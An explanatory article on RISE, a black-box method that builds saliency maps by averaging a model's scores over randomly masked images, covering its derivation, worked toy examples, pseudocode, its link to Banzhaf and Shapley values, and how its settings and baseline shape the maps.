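# RISE: saliency maps from random masking, and their use on vision-language models

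## What is a saliency map, and what does "black-box" mean here?

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) estimates which parts of an image a trained model relies on to produce a particular output. It hides random parts of the image many times, records the model's output each time, and combines the results into a map of how important each part of the image is to that output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced RISE at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2018 for image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image and return a probability for each object category on a fixed list. Researchers have since proposed using it on models that handle images and text together.

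The 2018 RISE paper begins with a mistake by ResNet50, a popular image classifier. Given a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, the network detected sheep but also predicted a cow. RISE produced a map for each prediction. The "sheep" map marked the white animals and the "cow" map marked the black one, so the network had misclassified the black sheep as a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training data may have held few black sheep. This is a guess, because a map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not why the network treats it as evidence. In a second example, ResNet50 gave a photograph of two birds a score of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and the map showed that most of the "person" score came from the bird on the left.

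### Maps and target scores

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, the same size as the image, that represent how much each part of the image matters to one output of a model. People usually view it as a coloured overlay, with red for the parts that matter most. It is also commonly called an "importance map", "heat map" or "attribution map".

Each map is for one image and one output, which has to be a single number, here called the target score. For the sheep photograph, the target score was the probability of "cow" in one map and the probability of "sheep" in the other. The two maps differ even though both used the same photograph and network. A classifier with 1,000 categories therefore has 1,000 possible maps for every photograph, so whoever makes a map has to choose the target first.

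*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern an individual prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Saliency maps are local, so the cow map is good evidence about one photograph but weak evidence about how ResNet50 handles black sheep in general. Judging that would require maps for many photographs. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also distinguishes attribution from interpretability. A saliency map provides attribution, which divides one prediction into contributions from parts of the input, but not interpretability, which is how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure.

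A map that looks right can also be wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. The correct map for that network would mark the grass, though most people would consider it a failure, and a neat outline of the cow would be misleading. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model relies on, rather than how plausible it looks to people. Comparing maps with outlines drawn by human annotators cannot show how faithful they are, so the 2018 paper also proposed two automatic tests, deletion and insertion, which remove or add pixels in the map's order of importance and track the target score.

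### White-box and black-box methods

Most of the computation in making a saliency map consists of forward and backward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass goes through the network in the opposite direction and computes gradients, which measure how much the target score would change if a pixel or internal value changed very slightly. Anyone who can submit an image and read the scores can run a forward pass, but running a backward pass requires access to the network itself.

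"Black box" has two meanings in this literature, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin use both in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They write that machine learning models remain mostly black boxes, meaning that people do not understand them. They also want an explanation method to treat the model as a black box, meaning that it should assume nothing about the model's internals. Only the second meaning matters for RISE. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and output scores, while a white-box method uses gradients, attention weights or activations (the values of the network's units for a given input). The distinction applies to the method rather than the model, so a black-box method can run on a network whose weights are public.

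Such a method still needs a number from the model. A service that returned only the word "cow" would give a yes or no instead of a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for that case, but a yes or no cannot show a drop in the model's confidence from 90% to 60%.

Grad-CAM is the white-box method in RISE's main comparison. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and store the responses in grids called feature maps. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the target score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer, averages that gradient into one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. On the networks of the time, this gave a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which was then enlarged to the size of the image. The procedure takes one forward pass and part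 of a backward pass.

Attention maps come from transformers, the architecture behind the vision-language models described below. A transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each position in its input draws on every other position. An attention map displays the weights that fall on the patches of the image. Anyone with access to the model's internals can produce one with little extra computation, because the forward pass already computes the weights. Researchers disagree about whether attention maps explain the output. Sarpong and Commey report the finding that quite different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction. When that happens, the weights alone cannot identify what the prediction depended on. Sarpong and Commey also report a milder view, that an attention map is one plausible hypothesis and still needs testing.

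The black-box alternative is to change the image and measure how the score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) did this with sliding-window occlusion, moving a grey square across a picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Each position of the square requires a forward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues, whose maps looked very similar to occlusion maps, reported that their own method took orders of magnitude less computation.

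LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides several regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) defines as contiguous patches that share colour or brightness. It then greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels were visible. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around 10 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also described a limit that applies to more than LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels will explain the label, because the cause is not in any one region. RISE needs no superpixels, which Petsiuk and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer it, since superpixel boundaries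 may not match the regions that the model uses.

Covert and colleagues place occlusion, LIME and RISE in a family of 26 methods that simulate removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion, LIME and RISE all examine the prediction and replace hidden parts with a fixed value, so they differ mainly in how they summarise the results. Occlusion reports the effect of removing one region from an otherwise complete image. LIME fits an additive model and reports its coefficients. RISE reports the average score over the images in which a part stayed visible.

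### Two kinds of vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well an image and a text match, while others write text in reply to an image and a question. The target score differs between the two kinds.

CLIP is the standard example of a matching model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the two vectors have the same length. The output is their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs, and raised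 each image's similarity to its own text while lowering its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

CLIP can be used as a classifier. A user writes one short text per category, such as "a photo of a sheep" and "a photo of a cow", and picks the text with the highest similarity to the image. A softmax can then turn the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. Whether a saliency map is based on the similarity or the probability matters, because the similarity of the image to "a photo of a cow" depends only on that text, while the probability also depends on the other texts on the list. *LEMON* (2026), which proposes a different explanation method, treats CLIP as a black box that receives an image and a text, made by joining a question and a candidate answer, and returns a single compatibility score. The method does not use CLIP's weights, although they have been public since 2021.

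Generative models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP's text encoder also reads its input as tokens, from a vocabulary of 49,152. At each step, a generative model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system then selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). A small trained matrix converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as those that represent words. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the question's tokens. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models work similarly. In Qwen2.5-VL, the image passes through a vision encoder and a small merging network, and the resulting patch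 vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The merging network in the later Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The still newer Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same insertion of visual tokens into the text sequence.

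The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the image, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer in place. For an answer of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, whose product is 0.36. Such products shrink quickly as answers grow longer, so researchers often use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The three log-probabilities are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and their sum is about −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable token. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the log-probability by the same amount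 as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because both halve the probability, even though the second fall is forty times larger.

Petsiuk and colleagues had already tried this type of target score in 2018, on a captioning model much older and smaller than LLaVA. Their score was the probability of the next word given the image and the sentence so far. For a photograph the model captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". They also made one for "white", which is not in the caption, because the method can score any word the user supplies.

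## How does RISE turn random masks into a saliency map?

A pixel's RISE score is the average target score over the masked images in which it stayed visible. A mask is a grid of numbers the same size as the image, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one. Multiplying the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, leaves the visible pixels unchanged and sets the others to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues write $I$ for the image, $M$ for a random mask, $\odot$ for the pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $f$ for the model's target score. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is then

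$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probability. The vertical bar means "given that", so the average covers only the masks that leave $\lambda$ visible. If the model relies on a pixel, the masks that keep it should score higher on average than the masks that keep an irrelevant pixel.

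For example, suppose an image has four cells. A and B show the front and back halves of a cow, and C and D show grass. The target score is the probability of "cow". The model gives 0.9 if A and B are both visible, 0.3 if only one of them is, and 0.1 if neither is, whether or not the grass is visible. Each cell is visible with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

When A is visible, B is also visible half the time, so the importance of A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. B also gets 0.6, by the same calculation. When C is visible, A and B are both visible a quarter of the time, exactly one of them is visible half the time, and neither is visible a quarter of the time. The importance of C is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4, and D gets the same. The grass scores 0.4 rather than 0 because 0.4 is the model's average score over all masks, whether or not they show the grass.

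### From an average to a weighted sum of masks

Read literally, the definition asks for a separate average for every pixel, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of them. A short derivation in the 2018 paper shows that one set of masks is enough for the whole map. It starts by writing the expected value as a sum over every possible mask $m$:

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(\lambda) = 1].$$

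By the definition of conditional probability, the last factor equals $P[M = m, M(\lambda) = 1]$ divided by $P[M(\lambda) = 1]$. The numerator is the probability of drawing the mask $m$ and having $\lambda$ visible. If $m$ shows $\lambda$, that is just the probability of drawing $m$, and if $m$ hides $\lambda$, it is zero. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, both cases fit into the product $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$, which gives

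$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m].$$

The probability that $\lambda$ is visible also equals the expected value of $M(\lambda)$, because $M(\lambda)$ can only be 0 or 1. In RISE this is the keep probability $p$. The score $f(I \odot m)$ and the probability $P[M = m]$ do not depend on $\lambda$, so the same equation holds for the whole grid of pixels at once:

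$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m\, P[M = m].$$

RISE's saliency map is a weighted sum of the masks. Each mask shows which parts of the image were visible, and its weight is the model's score for the masked image times the probability of drawing that mask.

In the toy image there are 16 possible masks, each with probability 1/16. Cell A is visible in eight of them, four with B (scoring 0.9 each) and four without (scoring 0.3 each). Those scores add up to 4.8. Dividing by 16 gives 0.3, and dividing by the keep probability of 0.5 gives 0.6, as before. Cell C is also visible in eight masks, but only two of them show both halves of the cow. Four show one half and two show neither, so the scores add up to 3.2, and the same two divisions give 0.4.

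### Sampling instead of trying every mask

The exact sum runs over every mask, and the number of masks doubles with each extra cell. Covert and colleagues list RISE among the methods that would need to examine all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ parts to get an exact answer. A 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion, masks. A model scoring a thousand images per second would take nearly 18,000 years to score them all.

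RISE draws $N$ masks at random and uses the Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an expected value with the average over a random sample:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_i).$$

The factor $P[M = m]$ no longer appears because sampling already weights each mask by its probability. A mask that is twice as likely is drawn about twice as often.

The toy image is small enough to do this by hand. To avoid choosing convenient masks, we take the decimals of $e$ (2.71828…) in groups of four, one digit per cell, and make a cell visible if its digit is odd. The first eight masks are as follows.

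| Mask | Digits | Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7182 | A, B | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8182 | B | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8459 | C, D | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0452 | C | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3536 | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0287 | D | 0.1 |
| 7 | 4713 | B, C, D | 0.3 |
| 8 | 5266 | A | 0.3 |

Cell A is visible in masks 1, 5 and 8, whose scores add up to 2.1. The estimate divides this by $N \times p$, which is 8 × 0.5 = 4, and gives 0.525. For C, masks 3, 4, 5 and 7 add up to 1.4, which gives 0.35. Carrying on with the next eight groups of digits (2497, 7572, 4709, 3699, 9595, 7496, 6967 and 6277) gives these running estimates:

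| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 masks | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After 8 masks | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.125 |
| After 16 masks | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| Exact | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The average error across the four cells falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to about 0.06, but the individual estimates don't all improve. B is exactly right from the start by luck, and C is further from its true value after 16 masks than after eight. Reading the decimals of π the same way gives a different draw, with estimates of 0.86, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.59 after 16 masks. These are much further off, but both halves of the cow still score higher than the grass.

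Part of the error comes from the divisor. Cell A was visible in only three of the first eight masks, but the formula divides by four, the number expected at $p = 0.5$. Dividing by three would have given 0.7, the average score when A was visible. With thousands of masks, the expected and actual counts differ by only a small percentage.

### How RISE draws a mask

The toy masks switch whole cells on and off. Petsiuk and colleagues saw two problems with randomly masking each pixel of a real image independently. A 224 by 224 image would have $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate. Independent masking would also cover the image in speckle, and slight changes in pixel values can shift a network's score considerably. The scores might then reflect the network's response to speckle rather than the loss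 of any part of the scene.

RISE instead draws a coarse grid and enlarges it. For a 224 by 224 image and a 7 by 7 grid, the steps are:

1. Set each of the 49 cells to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. The nominal cell size is 224 / 7 = 32 pixels, so the result is one cell taller and one cell wider than the image.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

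Bilinear interpolation gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values, with closer values counting for more. A pixel halfway between a visible cell and a hidden one gets a mask value of 0.5, so it appears at half strength. The enlarged mask therefore fades gradually from visible to hidden and doesn't add sharp edges to the image, which a network may treat as objects. In discussing their insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval patch on a plain background could lead a classifier to predict "balloon".

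The random offset moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask. Without it, every mask would divide the picture along the same lines, and no mask could separate two objects in the same cell. The offset gives each of the $2^{49}$ grids about a thousand possible positions, but the total is still a tiny fraction of the number of masks possible if each pixel were chosen independently.

Enlarging the grid also changes what the formula computes, because the derivation assumed masks of zeros and ones and the enlarged masks contain values in between. Covert and colleagues point out that one has to ignore this step to read the result as the model's mean score when a pixel is visible. With the enlarged masks, each score is weighted by how visible the pixel was. If a mask shows a pixel at a quarter of full strength and the model returns 0.8, the mask adds 0.2 to that pixel's total.

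The effect on the map is easy to work out. Suppose that the offset is fixed and that interpolation gives pixel $\lambda$ a share $w_j$ of each nearby cell $j$, where the shares add up to 1. The mask value at the pixel is $\sum_j w_j M_j$, where $M_j$ is 1 if cell $j$ is visible and 0 if not. Its expected value is still $p$, and the importance of the pixel becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M)\, M(\lambda)]}{p} = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M_j = 1].$$

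Each pixel therefore gets a blend of the values of the cells around it, and averaging over the random offsets smooths the map further. A pixel halfway between cells A and C of the toy image would score about 0.5. RISE maps look smooth because of how the method generates its masks, so a gradual fade at the edge of a highlighted area is not evidence that the model's reliance fades in the same way. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) justify the smoothing in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* on the grounds that importance is a matter of degree and pixels close to an important pixel are often important too.

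Most classifiers first preprocess an image, for example by subtracting a fixed average colour from every pixel. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, explain that RISE multiplies by the mask after this step, so a hidden pixel takes whatever colour the preprocessing turns into zero. If the network subtracts an average colour, hidden pixels take that average colour. Applying the mask to the original file instead gives black patches, and so a different baseline image.

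### The original settings

Petsiuk and colleagues used 224 by 224 images, a 7 by 7 grid and $p = 0.5$ throughout. They drew 4,000 masks per map for VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. On average, a mask shows about half the image, and each cell is visible in about 4,000 of the 8,000 ResNet50 masks. They said they chose the number of masks empirically but did not describe how, and Brunke and colleagues remark that the RISE paper does not explain the choice of settings.

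The number of masks affects only how close the estimate comes to $S$, but the keep probability and the grid size change $S$ itself. Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of perturbed inputs as the defining choice in methods such as RISE, because it determines which altered images count as the neighbourhood of the original. In the toy image, the gap between the exact values for A and B and those for C and D is 0.216 at $p = 0.1$ (0.36 against 0.144), 0.2 at $p = 0.5$, and less than 0.06 at $p = 0.9$ (0.84 against 0.784). At $p = 0.9$, most of the image is visible, so both halves of the cow are usually present whichever cell one looks at, and the averages barely differ.

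The grid size sets how much detail a map can show. Brunke and colleagues tried grids from 3 to 7 cells wide on photographs of dogs, and the finer grids gave more distinct peaks on the individual animals. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about six cells per side gave accurate but coarse maps. If the cells are very small and $p$ is also low, a single mask is unlikely to show a whole feature such as a face, so the model may rarely receive enough of it to respond.

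Sakowicz also noticed that some random grids are entirely hidden or entirely visible. Such a mask uses a forward pass but doesn't help distinguish one part of the image from another. In the toy example, this happens in two of the 16 possible masks. On a 7 by 7 grid at $p = 0.5$ it practically never happens, but at $p = 0.02$ about 37% of the grids would hide everything. Sakowicz changed the mask generator to exclude these grids.

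### The procedure in code

The method fits in a few lines of pseudocode, where the model appears only once, as a function that takes an image and returns scores.

```
function RISE(model, image, N = 8000, grid = 7, p = 0.5):
    H, W = height and width of image
    cell_h, cell_w = floor(H / grid), floor(W / grid)
    total = 0 for every class and every pixel

    repeat N times:
        small  = grid × grid array, each entry 1 with probability p, else 0
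        large  = small enlarged to (H + cell_h) × (W + cell_w), bilinear
        dy, dx = random whole numbers, 0 to cell_h and 0 to cell_w
        mask   = the H × W window of large that starts at (dy, dx)
        scores = model(image × mask)      # one forward pass
        for each class c:
            total[c] = total[c] + scores[c] × mask

    return total / (N × p)
```

No mask depends on the result of another, so a program can score many masked images in parallel. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, an open implementation with the same default settings as the pseudocode, processes the images in batches of 32.

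That implementation also departs from the paper in ways that affect numerical comparisons. It divides the total by $N$ but not by $p$, so the toy values would be 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, though the ranking of the pixels stays the same. It also applies a sigmoid, which converts each class's output separately to a value between 0 and 1, where the paper used class probabilities. This changes the relative weights of the masks and can change the shape of a map as well as its scale. Its documentation describes $p$ as the probability of hiding a cell, but the code uses it as the probability of keeping one, so the two agree only when $p$ is 0.5.

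Explaining more classes adds no forward passes, because a classifier scores every class each time it runs and the masks don't depend on the class being explained. RISE can weight the same 8,000 masks by the "sheep" scores for one map and by the "cow" scores for another. Facebook's code does this for all classes at once by multiplying the table of scores by the masks, once per batch. A tutorial for DIANNA, a software toolkit for explaining models, generates maps for 1,000 classes from one run of 1,000 masks.

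The saving applies only to scores from the same forward pass. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the map for "horse" uses the partial sentence "A", and the map for "carriage" uses "A horse and". Passes with "A" give a probability for every possible next word, so they can be used to map any of those words, but they don't give the probability of "carriage" after "A horse and".

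## What does a RISE score measure, and what does it miss?

A RISE score is the model's average score over all masked images plus an amount that depends on the part of the image. The average is the same everywhere in the image. In the toy image above, the grass scored 0.4 and each half of the cow scored 0.6, so only the extra 0.2 is specific to the cow.

### The floor and the contrast

Suppose that each cell is either fully visible or fully hidden, and is visible with probability $p$ independently of the others. For one cell, let $\mu_1$ be the mean target score over the masks that show it and $\mu_0$ the mean over the masks that hide it. A share $p$ of the masks show the cell and a share $1-p$ hide it, so the overall mean is

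$$\mathbb{E}[f] = p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0.$$

The cell's RISE score $S$ is $\mu_1$. Subtracting the overall mean from $\mu_1$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, and therefore

$$S = \mathbb{E}[f] + (1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The first term is a baseline shared by every cell in the map, and the second is the cell's contrast. For cell A of the toy image, $\mu_1$ is 0.6. With A hidden, the model gives 0.3 half the time and 0.1 the other half, so $\mu_0$ is 0.2. The contrast is therefore 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. For the grass, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are both 0.4, so the contrast is zero.

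A cell can score below the floor, despite the name, if the target score tends to be lower when the cell is visible. In the 16-mask run above, grass cell D scored 0.313, below the floor of 0.388, which is the mean score of those 16 masks. Without that comparison, 0.313 could be misread as modest support for "cow". D's true contrast is zero, so it fell below the floor only because of which masks were sampled.

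The floor varies greatly from image to image. Hatakeyama and colleagues report values from 0.016 to 0.023 in a map of one traffic sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 in a map of another. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would select nothing in the first map and everything in the second. Colour overlays hide this difference because plotting software usually stretches each map's own range over the full colour scale, which makes a spread of 0.007 look as large as a spread of 0.175.

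Their remedy, "debiased" RISE, is to map $\mu_1-\mu_0$ directly:

$$\mu_1-\mu_0 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{M_i(\lambda)-p}{p(1-p)}\,f(I\odot M_i).$$

The formula uses the same masks and scores as RISE, so it needs no extra forward passes. It equals the RISE estimate minus the mean score of the $N$ masked images, all divided by $1-p$, so anyone who has kept that mean can convert an existing map. In the published examples, the backgrounds were near zero, and for a photograph classified as "suit" the area around the necktie was negative. The conversion moves the zero point but keeps the pixels in the same order.

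### The Banzhaf value and the Shapley value

Game theorists studied the difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ before RISE. A cooperative game consists of players and a rule that assigns a value to every group of players, called a coalition. Here the players are the $d$ cells, and the value $v(T)$ of a coalition $T$ is the target score when only the cells in $T$ are visible. The marginal contribution of cell $i$ to $T$ is the increase in value when it joins, $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)$.

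Because RISE draws the cells independently, the other cells follow the same distribution whether or not cell $i$ is visible. The difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is therefore the average marginal contribution of cell $i$ to a random coalition of the others. At $p=0.5$ every coalition is equally likely, and the average is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\right],$$

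where $D$ is the set of all cells. This is the Banzhaf value, which generalises an index of voting power from the 1960s. Covert and colleagues call RISE closely related to it, but note that RISE disregards the coalitions without cell $i$. That is true of the formula, but the omission matters less than it seems. At $p=0.5$ a RISE score is the floor plus half the Banzhaf value, so the two rank the cells identically.

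The better-known Shapley value also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition size the same total weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\left[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\right].$$

Shapley values add up to the gap between the model's score on the complete image and its score with everything hidden, a property known as efficiency, but Banzhaf values don't have to. Suppose a model gives 0.9 if at least one of three cells is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each cell's Shapley value is 0.267, and the three add up to the gap of 0.8. Each cell's Banzhaf value is 0.2, because the cell changes the score in only one of the four coalitions of the other two, and the three add up to 0.6. A RISE contrast is therefore not a share of the prediction, and two cells that each have a quarter of the total contrast do not account for half of the model's score.

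The gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf values widens as more cells carry the same evidence. If any one of ten cells is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.08 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.0016. The Banzhaf value is so small because, at $p=0.5$, the other nine cells are almost never all hidden, so showing the tenth almost never changes the output.

### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

Averaging marginal contributions also discards information about how cells interact. For example, suppose the scores of two models depend only on cells A and B, again with $p=0.5$. One model gives a high score if either cell is visible, like a classifier that can recognise a cow from its head or its hindquarters. The other gives a high score only if both are visible.

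| | Either suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither cell visible | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with one cell visible | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with both cells visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Floor | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| RISE score of A and of B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hiding A in the complete image does not change the score of the model for which either cell suffices, but it lowers the score of the model that needs both from 0.9 to 0.1. The contrast is 0.2 for both models, and overlays drawn from their maps would look the same.

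The floors differ, but a floor is one number for the whole image, so it cannot show which cells are redundant. Suppose a model's score is the average of the two rules, where either A or B is enough to satisfy the first and the second requires both C and D. The floor is 0.5 and all four cells score 0.6, so the map doesn't show which pair is redundant.

Switching to Shapley values would not help, since for two players they equal the Banzhaf values. The LIME method described above has the same limit. Covert and colleagues show that fitting an additive model to all coalitions, with equal weights and no penalty, gives the Banzhaf values as coefficients. For both toy models, this fit gives A and B coefficients of 0.4 and misses the true score by 0.2 on each of the four possible masks. Occlusion distinguishes the two models, but it would give A and B zero importance in the model where either suffices.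 Methods that estimate interactions between regions address the problem directly, and a later section compares them with RISE.

Changing the keep probability gives some of the missing information. These are the values of $\mu_1-\mu_0$ for each cell:

| Keep probability | Either suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

When little of the image is visible, a cell that suffices alone matters a great deal, while a cell that needs a partner matters little because the partner is usually hidden. The pattern reverses when most of the image is visible. Two RISE runs, one with a low keep probability and one with a high one, would distinguish the toy models but take twice as many forward passes. The comparison is harder to interpret on a photograph, because an image with 90% of its area hidden is also a much more unusual input than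 one with 10% hidden.

Brunke and colleagues ran RISE repeatedly on a photograph of several goldfish. The runs disagreed with each other at $p=0.5$ but agreed at $p=0.1$. They suggest this may be because at least one fish nearly always remains visible when half the image is uncovered, so almost every masked image gets a high score. In the ten-cell model above, the contrast of each cell is 0.0008 at $p=0.5$ and 0.28 at $p=0.1$.

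### Settings that change the question

The keep probability $p$ determines which masked images the score describes. On a 7 by 7 grid at $p=0.5$, about 95% of masks show between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells, and the chance that a mask shows the complete photograph is one in 563 trillion. A standard RISE map therefore describes how the model behaves when about half the image is hidden. The map is supposed to explain the prediction on the complete photograph, but it does so only to the extent that the model relies on the same parts in both cases.

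Grid size matters in the same way, because it determines what counts as one player. In the example with three cells, any one of which is enough, each cell has a Banzhaf value of 0.2. If the first two are merged into a larger cell, the merged cell gets 0.4, the sum of its parts. But the third cell also rises from 0.2 to 0.4, because there is now only one other cell that is enough on its own, instead of two. A coarser grid can therefore change the scores of unmerged cells as well as blur the map. Brunke and colleagues varied $p$ and the grid together on the goldfish photograph and got clearly different maps, even among the settings where repeated runs agreed.

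RISE settings vary in current work. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses an 8 by 8 grid and 4,000 masks, and its formula, like Facebook's code, leaves out the division by $p$. The paper uses RISE as a control. If a white-box method beats RISE, the paper attributes the win to the fit between that method and the model's architecture. RISE is a reasonable control for access to the model's internals, but its results also depend on its grid, keep probability and baseline image. A white-box method could win because one of those suits the model badly.

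The enlarged masks no longer split cleanly into those that show a pixel and those that hide it, but the floor survives in a more general identity:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(I\odot M),\,M(\lambda)\right)}{p}.$$

The covariance is positive if the score tends to be higher than average when the pixel is more visible than average. For masks of zeros and ones, it equals $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, which recovers the earlier formula. With soft masks, the contrast also depends on how the model treats dimmed pixels. If the model recognises a face at half strength as easily as at full strength, masks that dim the face by half score as high as masks that show it fully, and the contrast shrinks.

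The smoothing described above also limits the resolution. If the target score depended on the visibility of a single pixel, bilinear interpolation with random offsets would turn that pixel into a smooth blob about 1.4 cells wide at half its peak value, or roughly 50 pixels on a 224-pixel image with a 7 by 7 grid. Using more masks would not sharpen it. Two small features closer together than this width, such as the eyes of a distant animal, merge into one peak.

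### What replaces the hidden parts

Every score also depends on the baseline image, which fills in where the mask hides the original. With a baseline $A$, the model receives $I\odot M + A\odot(1-M)$. Multiplying the original by the mask alone is the same as setting $A$ to zero.

The dependence on the baseline is easy to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a pixel with brightness $x$, weight $w$ and baseline brightness $a$, the difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is $w(x-a)$ at any keep probability. For a dark pixel with $x=0.2$ and $w=3$, the difference is 0.6 against a black baseline of 0, −0.9 against a grey baseline of 0.5, and −2.4 against a white baseline of 1. The pixel therefore supports the prediction when compared with black and opposes it when compared with grey or white. A pixel that already matches the baseline gets zero,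 because hiding it changes nothing.

Brunke and colleagues tested the effect on ResNet-50, using photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They compared five baselines: black, grey, white, a blurred copy of the photograph, and the colour that preprocessing turns into zero, which Petsiuk and colleagues had used. They made each map for the network's top class, using 16,384 masks. They left out photographs for which three independent sets of masks gave clearly different maps, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the remaining differences between baselines. In one photograph, the baseline changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one baseline and its feet with a different one.

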